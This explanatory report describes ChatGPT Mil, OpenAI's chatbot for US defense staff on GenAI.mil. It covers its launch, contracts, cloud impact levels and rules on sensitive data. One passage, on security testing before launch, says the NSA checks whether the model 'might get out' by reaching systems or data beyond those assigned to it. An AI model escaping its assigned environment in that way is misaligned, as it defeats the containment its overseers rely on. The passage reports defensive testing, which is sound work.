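# ChatGPT Mil: OpenAI's chatbot for US defense personnel

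## What is ChatGPT Mil, and who can use it?

ChatGPT Mil is a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI built for the United States military and the civilians who work for it. The Department of War launched it on 31 August 2026 on GenAI.mil, the department's web platform for commercial AI chatbots. It is for sensitive but unclassified work, mostly document-heavy tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The department said it could serve more than 3 million personnel, which is the size of the department's workforce. About 1.7 million of them had used GenAI.mil at least once by then.

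The department's legal name is still the Department of Defense, and only an act of Congress can change that, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. "Department of War" is a secondary designation that comes from an executive order of 5 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). "The Pentagon" means the same body.

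### The chatbot and its civilian twin

Every version of ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it by giving it passages from an enormous collection of writing and having it predict how each one continues. After each round, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right continuation more likely. Further training, much of it on examples and ratings from people, turns the model into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

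A chatbot is the service around such a model. The user types a request, the software passes it to the model along with the earlier conversation and any attached files, and the model generates a reply a fragment at a time. The reply is a plausible continuation, and it can be fluent but wrong. DefenseScoop described such systems' output as "convincing but not always correct". The Marine Corps message *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), which introduced GenAI.mil to Marines, told users to verify anything they took from the platform before using it officially, and held them accountable for the result.

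Anyone who has used the public version of ChatGPT would know how to use ChatGPT Mil. The department promised "a familiar commercial experience", with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are assistants that a user sets up once for a recurring task. The main differences are where the software runs and what happens to the text people enter. OpenAI announced the plan on 9 February 2026 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), which described a custom product running in authorized government cloud infrastructure. The company also promised that data from GenAI.mil would stay inside the government environment and would not be used to train its public or commercial models.

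A defense official told Nextgov, in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, that the department has to build a separate environment because it cannot put sensitive material on a commercial model. Other reporting suggests that this environment runs a separate installation of one of OpenAI's ordinary models, although the official's description of the product as "separate from the commercial model" could also mean that OpenAI trained a different model for the military. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told DefenseScoop that personnel would soon get GPT-5.6 Terra, and described it simply as OpenAI's latest frontier model, meaning its most advanced.

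ChatGPT Mil is part of OpenAI for Government, a program that OpenAI began in the summer of 2025 to bring its tools to government workers, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Joe Larson, a former senior Pentagon official, leads OpenAI's government business.

### GenAI.mil

Personnel use ChatGPT Mil through GenAI.mil, a platform the Department of War opened on 9 December 2025, almost nine months before ChatGPT Mil launched. The platform's only tool at first was Google's Gemini for Government, which the department's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) described as the first of several.

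The new tool launched abruptly. A pop-up on Pentagon computers invited people to try it, and some employees wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test, according to Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*. Posters and an email from the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, confirmed that the tool was real. Hegseth's memo of the same day instructed staff to log in and work the platform into their daily routines at once, according to Arroyo's (2025) summary for the legal publication Lawfare, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*.

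The armed services then began moving their people onto GenAI.mil. In January 2026 the Marine Corps made it the standard platform for general-purpose generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. A Navy memorandum that month gave Navy organizations until 30 April to switch, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). An older military chatbot, NIPRGPT, was being phased out. Marines could still use other systems that met government requirements, such as CamoGPT.

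Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, is responsible for the platform. In December 2025 the department credited the launch to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team in Michael's office, while the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) counts it among its own achievements. The two accounts are compatible because the CDAO has also reported to the under secretary since August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the move. In the ChatGPT Mil announcement, the department said it will keep expanding the use of AI through both the CDAO and the under secretary's office.

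On 18 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to an announcement that Soldier Systems (2026), a military equipment news site, republished. Existing programs were to continue without interruption. The launch documents for ChatGPT Mil predate the change and use the old name.

To log in, a person needs a common access card, the department's standard smart-card ID, and a connection to its nonclassified network, as Lopez reported when the platform opened. Military personnel, civilian employees and contractors all qualify. A paid subscription to consumer ChatGPT does not give access. The Marine Corps also requires its users to work on government equipment, which rules out personal phones and laptops. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security in peacetime, told its personnel in *Deployment of Government Developed Generative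 Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that they could use the platform too. These rules date from before ChatGPT Mil and cover the whole platform. The department named no narrower group of users when it added the OpenAI product.

The Department of War added ChatGPT Mil on the same day as Grok for Government, a version of the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company for federal users. The company supplies it under the name Starshield AI. Gemini was already available, so users could now get "a first, second and third opinion", as Lopez wrote for the department's news service in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. A defense official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text, and that people should be free to choose.

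The department also wants to avoid depending on any one supplier. A fourth chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, was on the original list but stayed off the platform after Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the limits the company wanted on military use.

### Controlled unclassified information

Most of the differences between ChatGPT Mil and an ordinary chatbot follow from one category of data, controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is government information that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to protect. It can include engineering drawings of military equipment, companies' bids for contracts, or a survey of the weak points in a base's fences and gates.

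Controlled unclassified information (CUI) falls between public information and classified information, which only people with a security clearance may read. An authorized official classifies information after judging that its release would damage national security, and labels it confidential, secret or top secret. Information about a single subject can fall into all three categories. For example, a photograph of an armored vehicle in a press release is public, the technical drawings for one of its spare parts may be CUI, and a report on which weapons can pierce its armor may well be classified.

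ChatGPT Mil is accredited at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest cloud-security level for sensitive unclassified data, so staff can use it with controlled unclassified information (CUI). Department policy bars them from putting CUI into commercial chatbots that lack this approval, including consumer ChatGPT. Contracting officers and supply clerks regularly handle CUI, so a chatbot limited to public material would be of little use to them. A person familiar with the product's uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, much of it routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. OpenAI has an interest in that description, but it matches the work the department listed at launch.

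Approval for CUI has not covered all unclassified information, and the rules on personal data have changed. In January 2026 the Marine Corps told its people not to put anything that identifies a person, or protected health information (a legal category that covers medical records), on GenAI.mil. When ChatGPT Mil launched, Military Times reported that Navy guidance prohibited both as well.

By late November, the restriction on personal data had loosened. According to Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines on a government web host, the current authorization allows 36 categories of personal data, including Social Security numbers, home addresses and biometrics. Health records are still prohibited, although "medical information" is among the permitted categories. Users have to judge the difference themselves, and the guide advises against submitting material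 when in doubt. The guide is a secondhand account of the authorization written for Marines, so other services may apply the rules differently.

### Classified work and combat

The department has not approved ChatGPT Mil for classified information at any level. Pasting a secret document into it is a security violation that can lead to administrative or disciplinary action, according to the guide for Marines. The same limit currently applies to all of GenAI.mil. In January the Marine Corps listed versions of GenAI.mil on more highly classified networks among the planned improvements but gave no date.

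Nextgov reported that officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon, speaking on background, said they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT is a poor fit for the battlefield because it needs a network connection and a great deal of computing power. The department is testing other tools for combat, some on classified networks. It also runs separate platforms, such as the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and choose targets.

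It is unclear how much weight to give the remark, because it came from unnamed officials describing what they wanted. Military Times later reported more firmly that the officials "do not intend" such use. Neither the department's launch announcement nor OpenAI's February statement contains a ban on combat use. In February OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its GenAI.mil models were compatible with "all lawful uses", the contract standard under which the department may use a product for anything the law permits.

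Unclassified work can also support combat. An OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that logistics staff at the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces around the world, would be natural users of ChatGPT Mil. They could use it to reconcile supply and maintenance reports or to draft transport requirements, which are also needed to move ammunition in wartime.

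## How did OpenAI come to build a ChatGPT for the Pentagon?

In January 2024, OpenAI dropped a ban on military use that would have ruled out a product like ChatGPT Mil. The company won a Pentagon contract in June 2025 and announced in February 2026 that it would bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. The chatbot went live nearly seven months later.

### The end of the ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI's usage policies once banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January 2024 the company rewrote the page and removed "military and warfare", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported. The new policy still prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

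OpenAI did not announce the change. It told The Intercept that it had rewritten the page to make it clearer, but its spokesperson, Niko Felix, also said it made the change because it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement that Verdict published, the company said the old wording had left it unclear whether such projects were allowed. Felix said the ban on weapons and on injuring people applied to the military too, but declined to say whether the broader ban on "harm" covered all military use.

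Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, had written about these risks with OpenAI researchers in 2022. She objected that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, pointing out that much of what armies do is lawful and that language models make mistakes that could kill civilians. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, expected the narrower wording to let OpenAI support a military's "operational infrastructures" as long as it stayed out of weapons development. ChatGPT Mil, which handles planning and logistics paperwork, is close to what Suchman described.

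It is unclear how much the old ban restrained anyone. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it intended to enforce the ban. The outlet also found signs among the custom GPTs on offer that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. The change probably mattered most for official contracts, which would have been hard to reconcile with a published ban.

### The services' own chatbots

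The Pentagon had its own doubts. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said most available AI systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima spent almost 18 months studying whether generative AI was reliable and useful. In December 2024 it gave its approval, subject to many technical safeguards and precautions, according to Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025).

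In June 2024, before the task force had finished, the Air Force released NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which built it, called it an "experimental bridge" that people could use while larger commercial tools went through the military's security checks. Staff used it to draft letters and background papers and to write code, and the laboratory collected data on how well it ran and how much computing power it used. The Air Force also wanted its people to have an approved tool so they would not paste sensitive data into public chatbots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

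More than 80,000 people tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, and about 700,000 from across the department had used it by the end. It ran on customized versions of publicly available models. The Air Force never named them, but they reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

The Army had its own chatbot, CamoGPT, and a workspace on the Ask Sage platform that let users choose between models. In April 2025, the Army blocked the Air Force's NIPRGPT from its networks over cybersecurity and data concerns. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reported that Gabriel Chiulli, a technology chief at the Army's cloud agency, described the block as part of a move from experiments to "how we're doing AI for real". His office wanted rules for AI in regular use. Some AI companies also objected to NIPRGPT, arguing that the Air Force was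 wasting time and money building something it could buy.

### The 2025 contract

On 16 June 2025 the department announced that the CDAO had awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The same day, the company launched OpenAI for Government, a program that brought together its existing government work, and called the contract the program's first partnership. OpenAI's government customers already included NASA, the Treasury and the national laboratories, and it sold agencies a version of its chatbot called ChatGPT Gov.

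The department and the company described the contract differently. According to DefenseScoop, the department wanted prototypes for national security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means running the organization. OpenAI (2025) wrote mainly about administration: improving how service members and their families get health care, making data on programs and purchases easier to review, and supporting cyber defense. A CDAO official told Breaking Defense that the project would include prototypes of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. These descriptions did not include a chatbot for the whole workforce. An OpenAI official said all uses had to comply with the company's policies, which still prohibited developing or using weapons.

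The $200 million was a ceiling, and the department committed just under $2 million of it at the start. The contract was a prototype "other transaction agreement", a type of deal exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. The department expected the work to finish in July 2026.

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO (2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to OpenAI and three competitors: Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI's award appears to be its June contract, not a second one. The office said the awards would help the department develop AI agents for a range of missions, and described its approach as "commercial-first".

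Neither the Department of War nor OpenAI named the contract that pays for ChatGPT Mil or gave a price when they announced or launched it. The department called the launch "the adoption phase of an enterprise partnership" that the two had established in 2025, which suggests a link to the CDAO contract. But that contract was for prototypes, and the work was due to end a month before ChatGPT Mil appeared. In February 2026 OpenAI said the GenAI.mil project would build on its existing CDAO pilot, which makes them sound like separate projects.

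In August 2025 OpenAI also offered ChatGPT to federal agencies at a discount through the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government. The department may have used that deal, extended the 2025 contract or signed a new one, so the $200 million is not necessarily the price of ChatGPT Mil.

### One platform for the whole department

When the department opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, the Air Force brought forward the closure of NIPRGPT, which it had planned for 2026. It told staff to move to GenAI.mil or another approved system by 31 December, about three weeks after the new platform opened. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, the Air Force provided no data export tool. Chat histories would become unavailable and uploaded files would not transfer automatically, so users had to save anything they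 needed themselves. In its memo on the closure, the Air Force acknowledged that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need".

Officials mostly said the move to one platform was meant to end confusion and duplication. Before GenAI.mil, "it wasn't really clear where to go", Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the platform, said at an event, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. He said people also did not know what they could use AI for or what the rules were. The Marine Corps wanted to merge overlapping general-purpose tools into one system, according to MeriTalk. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, wrote that the service was "phasing out legacy AI systems" and simplifying what it offered, ExecutiveGov reported.

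NIPRGPT had also served its purpose. The Air Force had always meant it as a stopgap, and in December 2025 a commercial chatbot with the necessary clearance was available to everyone. An Air Force spokesperson said that lessons from NIPRGPT had shaped the requirements and safeguards for later systems. By early February 2026, every military branch except the Coast Guard had made GenAI.mil its main generative AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

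### From announcement to launch

Officials had said in December that ChatGPT would join the platform soon, and on 9 February 2026 the department and OpenAI both announced the plan. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* presented the deal as part of an AI strategy the department published in January. It did not discuss the risks of data leaks and factual errors. It also did not give a launch date, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* noted.

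On 16 June, Mohammed Husain, who leads some of OpenAI's cybersecurity work, said at a conference in Virginia, "I think we're going live extremely soon," and that the company hoped to make a broader announcement in early July. Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026) treated this as a forecast for the launch itself. On 2 July, the department was still planning to add models, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

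The Next Web wrote in June that the Pentagon had already added ChatGPT and Grok to the platform, but DefenseScoop (2026) reported on 12 June that both were still to come. ChatGPT Mil launched on 31 August, about eight weeks after the date Husain had given. Personnel initially got GPT-5.4 Terra, the version before the promised GPT-5.6 Terra, according to DefenseScoop.

Preparation and security testing are the main explanation for the long interval. Nextgov reported that work on a version for controlled unclassified information began in February, so the project was at an early stage when the two sides announced it. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". The department has to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their different security conditions, assemble the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. The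 Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency also have to be satisfied that the system is secure.

That account describes how the department prepares models in general, but it does not explain why ChatGPT Mil missed July. Officials gave no specific reason in the launch coverage. Grok was also late. The Pentagon had agreed to add it around December and promised it for "early 2026", but launched it on 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT Mil. Given the shared launch date, the most likely cause of both delays is something the two products had in common, such as the department's security approval or a decision to launch them together.

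Another possible cause is the department's dispute with Anthropic, which led it to start replacing Claude on its classified networks in the same months. That work could have taken up staff who would otherwise have prepared GenAI.mil, though no official has said it did.

### Why the department wanted several suppliers

The department did not plan to rely on OpenAI alone. On the day of the launch, an official told DefenseScoop that the department would keep building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". Vendor lock, or lock-in, occurs when a customer depends so heavily on one supplier that switching becomes slow or expensive. The supplier can then raise prices or set terms, and the customer has few alternatives if the product falls behind its competitors.

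In September 2026, Michael said the "number one idea" was "to get multiple models", according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said the Pentagon's decision to be "solely reliant on one model" would have been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic. The leading company changes every month or even every week, he said, so a military with a single supplier could find itself using an inferior model.

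The quarrel with Anthropic strengthened this argument but did not create the policy. The CDAO had chosen four companies in July 2025, and the department planned from the start to offer several models on GenAI.mil, although the platform depended on Google alone until the end of August 2026. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) quoted a Pentagon official in February as saying that a fourth model might "potentially" join later.

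Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave Air & Space Forces Magazine another reason for offering several models. He said that different systems excel at different work and that no single product would meet all the department's needs.

Having three chatbots on one website makes it easier to drop a supplier, but someone who has spent months building custom GPTs and projects in ChatGPT Mil may still have to rebuild them to use Gemini or Grok. NIPRGPT's users faced a similar problem when the Air Force closed it.

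In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) argue that the Anthropic dispute was a reminder of how much influence Silicon Valley has over the conduct of war. They trace the military's reliance on AI companies to decades of privatization. Adding suppliers reduces the power of each one, but the department still buys its most capable models from a handful of American companies.

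### What OpenAI said it gained

In February OpenAI gave two main reasons for joining GenAI.mil. It said that people responsible for defending the country should have the best tools available, and that democratic countries need to learn how AI, "with the proper safeguards", can protect people and prevent conflict. By taking part, it added, "we help shape the technical norms for how AI is deployed across government".

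OpenAI also had a commercial interest, which it did not mention. Breaking Defense calculated that even the full $200 million of the 2025 contract would have equaled only 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual revenue the company claimed at the time. But the outlet thought OpenAI was "clearly anticipating further contracts" when it launched its government program alongside the award.

In June, Husain told the conference that Defense One covered that government users would want to process more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because the most valuable tasks need more of them. AI companies often charge by the token, so heavier use can be another source of revenue growth. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon pays for ChatGPT Mil that way.

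## How is sensitive data kept out of consumer ChatGPT?

ChatGPT Mil runs separately from consumer ChatGPT, in a government cloud not shared with the public. Pentagon rules limit who may work on such a cloud, how it connects to other networks and what the supplier may do with the data. OpenAI has said it does not train its public or commercial models on data from GenAI.mil. None of these protections apply if someone pastes a sensitive document into consumer ChatGPT instead.

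### The Pentagon's impact levels

A cloud is a set of servers that a provider runs and customers use over a network. The Pentagon sorts clouds by the information they may hold, on a scale of "impact levels". Each level reflects how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, writes the rules for providers. There are four levels in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025):

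| Level | Information it covers | Who may share the cloud | How most military users connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and unclassified information that needs little protection | Anyone, including the public | Over the internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) and other nonpublic mission data | Mainly governments and their contractors, sometimes other companies | From the unclassified military network, over a private link |
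| 5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies, and contractors running systems for them | From the unclassified military network, over a private link |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret | Federal agencies, and contractors running secret systems for the military | From the secret military network |

"National security system" is a legal category for computer systems that support work such as intelligence or the command of forces. Some of these systems hold no classified information, and those must be hosted at level 5 or higher. The scale does not cover information classified above secret.

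Level 4 is enough for much CUI, and the official responsible for the data decides whether it needs level 5. A level 5 product such as ChatGPT Mil can in principle take CUI at either level, although separate rules exclude some types of data.

### What level 5 requires

DISA has revised its rules since January 2025, so some details of the 2025 edition may be out of date. One revision came on 30 June 2026, two months before ChatGPT Mil launched.

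Under that edition, a level 5 cloud may serve only the federal government. Its hardware must be physically separate from hardware that serves the public, private companies, or state and local governments. Federal customers may share machines as long as software keeps their data apart. DISA is cautious about sharing mainly because a flaw in the software that divides up a server could let one customer reach another's files, and because police seizing a private customer's data could also take military data stored on the same disks.

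For a chatbot, the rule should mean that the servers that store military files and run the model do not also serve the public. There is some doubt about how strictly the rule applies, because a more general passage in the guide appears to allow separation by software alone at level 5, and DISA had marked the specific section on level 5 as under review.

The data must also stay under US legal jurisdiction. The provider must keep it in the United States or its outlying areas, or on the department's premises, unless an official approves another location.

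Provider staff with access to a level 5 system must be US citizens, US nationals or "US persons", a category that includes permanent residents. They also need background investigations, which the government grades from Tier 1, the lightest, to Tier 5. The 2025 edition of the rules required Tier 2 for staff without access to customers' data and Tier 4 for those with it. The June 2026 edition made Tier 3 the minimum for everyone with access to the system, according to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026). InfusionPoints sells help with these rules, so it has an interest in stressing how demanding they are.

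It is unclear whether ChatGPT Mil had to meet the newer standard at launch. Under the 2025 edition, a product already under assessment could finish under the old rules and meet the new ones at its next annual review. OpenAI and the department started work on the product in February. InfusionPoints also advises providers that don't meet the standard to record the gap and agree on a plan to close it.

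These rules restrict access by the provider's staff but do not eliminate it. DISA acknowledges that these employees typically have no approval to see customers' data but may be able to reach it through their duties.

Encryption is meant to reduce that risk by scrambling stored files so that only someone with the right key can read them. DISA wants the department alone to control the keys. An intruder or a provider's employee who copied a disk would then get nothing readable. The department could also destroy a file by deleting its key, without the provider's help.

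Some finished software products cannot work this way, and for those DISA requires officials to analyze the risk with the data's owners and formally accept it. Neither OpenAI's February statement nor the department's launch announcement mentions who holds the keys for ChatGPT Mil. A language model also has to work on readable text, so encrypting stored files does not protect them while the model is answering a question about them.

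Most military users reach a level 5 service from NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network, over a private connection. The traffic passes through a cloud access point, a gateway with firewalls and equipment that detects intruders. The gateway is mainly meant to protect the military network from the provider's systems. The service has to keep working if the department cuts its internet access during a conflict or a cyberattack.

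DISA notes that commercial and federal clouds with level 5 approval can still be reached from the internet, unless they are reserved for the department. A provider therefore also has to defend the internet side of its cloud, partly so that attackers cannot use it as a back door into NIPRNet.

### Accreditation and testing before launch

The department announced that ChatGPT Mil was "accredited" at level 5 but did not specify the type of approval. Under DISA's rules, there are usually two approvals. DISA first grants a provisional authorization, which covers one specific product and not everything its maker sells. An official in the part of the department that wants to use the product must then accept the remaining risk. DISA calls the provisional authorization "an acknowledgement of risk" and can withdraw it if the provider stops meeting the requirements.

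ChatGPT Mil's approval does not extend to consumer ChatGPT, even if the two use similar models. A chatbot running on an approved cloud inherits that cloud's protections, but DISA still has to assess the chatbot itself. OpenAI did not name ChatGPT Mil's cloud in its February statement.

The security checks start from the strictest standard in FedRAMP, the government-wide program for approving cloud products, and add military requirements. Reviewers also check where the data centers are, who runs them, and how closely the product's management systems are connected to the provider's corporate network. That connection matters because it could undo much of the separation.

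The former defense official who called the preparation "arduous" told Nextgov roughly how the work is divided. DISA builds the environment in which the model will run. The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's main codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. A model gets out if it reaches systems or data beyond those assigned to it, which is a greater concern when it can run code or operate other software.

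The official was speaking about GenAI.mil models in general, so the account does not show what the NSA tried against ChatGPT Mil, what it found or what OpenAI fixed. A current defense official said that ChatGPT Mil, like the GenAI.mil version of Gemini, has extra security functions, but Nextgov did not report what they are.

DISA's written rules also assign the NSA to evaluate cloud services that manage encryption keys. Each evaluation takes at least three months. ChatGPT Mil may not have needed a new evaluation if it used a key service that already had approval.

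eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026) pointed out that level 5 approval concerns the environment and the information it may hold. The approval does not establish that the model's answers are accurate.

### What OpenAI has promised

In February OpenAI said that data from GenAI.mil "remains isolated to the government environment" and that the company does not use it to train or improve its "public or commercial models". A defense official also called the product separate from the commercial model.

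The promise about training matters because a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text. If OpenAI trained its consumer model on a sensitive military document, a stranger might later extract parts of it. Deleting the file would not fix this, because its influence would be spread across the numbers inside the model.

OpenAI's wording does not rule out training a model that only the government uses. Such a model might be better at military forms and abbreviations, and it could stay inside the government environment, but it could still pass information between offices. For example, a contracting officer's notes on one company's bid might influence an answer to someone not authorized to see them. OpenAI has not said that it plans to train such a model.

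"The government environment" is also vague. It could mean a cloud that only the Department of War uses or one that it shares with other federal agencies, since level 5 permits either.

DISA's rules fill some of these gaps. The department owns whatever its users enter or create in a provider's cloud, and the provider may use it only as the contract allows. Providers may not "data mine" the department's files and communications for other purposes. That should rule out training any model on the data, including a government-only one, unless the department agrees.

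The contract could contain such an agreement, but the department has not said which contract covers ChatGPT Mil. Providers also normally own the usage logs they create, such as records for billing, planning capacity and spotting attacks. OpenAI could therefore learn a good deal about how personnel use the product without training on what they write.

### Personal data and health records

Reports that GenAI.mil bars personal and health information describe an early rule, which appears to have been only partly in force by late November 2026. When the platform opened in December 2025, sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had issued little guidance beyond a ban on uploading personal data. A Navy Department memorandum of 28 January 2026 banned personal and health information, according to CDO Magazine (2026).

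The newer authorization permits many kinds of personal data but not health records. The Semper Admin Portal guide gives 29 November as the date its editors received it, but does not say when it took effect. ExecutiveGov reported that the Navy planned to update its memorandum twice a year, so a change within the year was not surprising.

The original ban covered personal data even though such data is often CUI. Tully Legal, a law firm, lists both personal and health data as examples of CUI in its advice to service members. Approval for CUI in general is not always enough, because some types need a further assessment, for instance of privacy risks. NIPRGPT, the Air Force's earlier chatbot, also ran at level 5, but the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ* barred personal data, health information and export-controlled data, which can include technical details of weapons.

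The Army had similar worries about the first military chatbots. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told Breaking Defense (2025) that they had been great for training, but that "the security posture wasn't where we felt comfortable". Garciga was concerned about personal data and, in a couple of instances, sensitive contract data, but argued that commercial AI companies had since put a lot of work into security.

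### One spreadsheet, two chatbots

Suppose a Marine supply sergeant has a spreadsheet listing a unit's trucks, their faults, the parts on order and the mechanics assigned to each repair. The spreadsheet is marked CUI because it reveals how many trucks could move at short notice. The sergeant wants a list of the most urgent missing parts.

The sergeant first opens consumer ChatGPT and uploads the file. The upload itself breaks the department's rules and is a data spill, the official term for classified or controlled information reaching a system without approval to hold it. DISA's rules call for an immediate report and response. The department holds no encryption keys for OpenAI's consumer service, so it cannot destroy the file itself. It would have to ask OpenAI to remove the file or rely on the sergeant to delete the chat.

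The sergeant then does the same job in ChatGPT Mil, after logging in with a smart card on a government computer. The sergeant may have to convert the spreadsheet before uploading it, because the Marine Corps message from January lists PDF, Word and plain text as the formats GenAI.mil accepts. That list predates ChatGPT Mil, which may accept more.

In January, the sergeant would have had to remove the mechanics' names. Under the authorization described in November, the names can stay, though the guide for Marines advises submitting only the personal data that a task needs.

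GenAI.mil's documented method for answering questions about an uploaded file is retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds the passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model along with the question, so the model does not have to be trained on the file.

The table compares what happens to the file in each case. "Documented" means a rule or official statement describes the step, and "inferred" means the step follows from level 5 rules or the way such services normally work.

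| | Consumer ChatGPT | ChatGPT Mil |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the file go? | To OpenAI's commercial systems (inferred) | To an authorized government cloud (documented), over a private link from the military network (inferred) |
| Who can see it? | The sergeant, and OpenAI staff with the right access (inferred) | The sergeant, and possibly department administrators and vetted provider staff (inferred) |
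| How long does it stay? | In 2025, until the user deleted the chat and normally up to 30 days longer; this may have changed | Chat histories last from one session to the next on GenAI.mil (documented), so the file may too (inferred); the Marine Corps message gives no time limit |
| Can OpenAI train a model on it? | Yes, unless the sergeant has opted out (documented) | Not a public or commercial model (documented); a government-only model would depend on the contract (inferred) |

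The Air Force JAG Corps' *Large Language Models* mentions the consumer opt-out and warns the service's lawyers and paralegals about the risks of such tools. It urges users to read each product's terms because companies treat prompts differently and can change their policies. Opting out would reduce the harm from the sergeant's first upload, but the file would still be on a system not approved to hold it.

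### Logs, records and public access

The rules that keep military data away from the public also require a provider to be able to isolate one federal customer's data, so that authorized officials can search it without the provider's involvement. DISA intends this for criminal investigations and legal disputes, among other things. Conversations that personnel have with ChatGPT Mil may therefore not be private from their employer.

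Providers also have to keep audit logs, which record activity on a system, and share them as the contract requires. Garciga told Breaking Defense that commercial AI companies had become better at keeping the records needed for accountability and oversight. The launch announcement for ChatGPT Mil does not specify what the chatbot's logs contain or how long they are kept.

If the department stops using a product, the provider must return the department's data in a standard format, supply the relevant logs, and then delete what it holds or make it irretrievable. The provider owes this to the part of the department that runs the service, not to individual users, so a user could still lose access to old chats, as happened when NIPRGPT closed.

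Members of the public can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and a CUI marking does not by itself exempt a document. If the sergeant's parts list goes into an official report, the usual rules on keeping and releasing records apply to that report. It is less clear how they apply to the conversation that produced the list, and the Marine Corps message does not address this. For accountability, the Semper Admin Portal guide recommends keeping documentation of any official product made with AI help.

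### What separation cannot prevent

ChatGPT Mil's secure environment does not stop users from entering material the system is not approved to hold, such as a secret paragraph. Its separation from consumer ChatGPT keeps that material from the public, but Tully Legal warns that misusing AI tools in this way can be punishable under several articles of military law.

Such a spill is harder to clean up in the cloud than on an ordinary computer, where technicians can take the disk offline and wipe it. Cloud software copies and moves data automatically, so nobody may know which disks hold the text, and other customers may be using those disks. DISA therefore prefers to delete the encryption key and the keys for any backups. Someone also has to remove readable copies, such as text in the memory of a running server. With finished software such as a chatbot, the department depends on the provider to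 build in tools for this.

Sensitive text could also leak through web searches. The Marine Corps message lists "secure web grounding", which means basing answers on web pages, among GenAI.mil's features. If a chatbot included part of a CUI file in a query to an outside search engine, that text would leave the government environment. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told DefenseScoop that ChatGPT Mil has an "Offline Search capability" that can be refreshed with new information. The name suggests that it searches stored material instead of the live web, which would avoid this problem, but the description is too brief to be sure.

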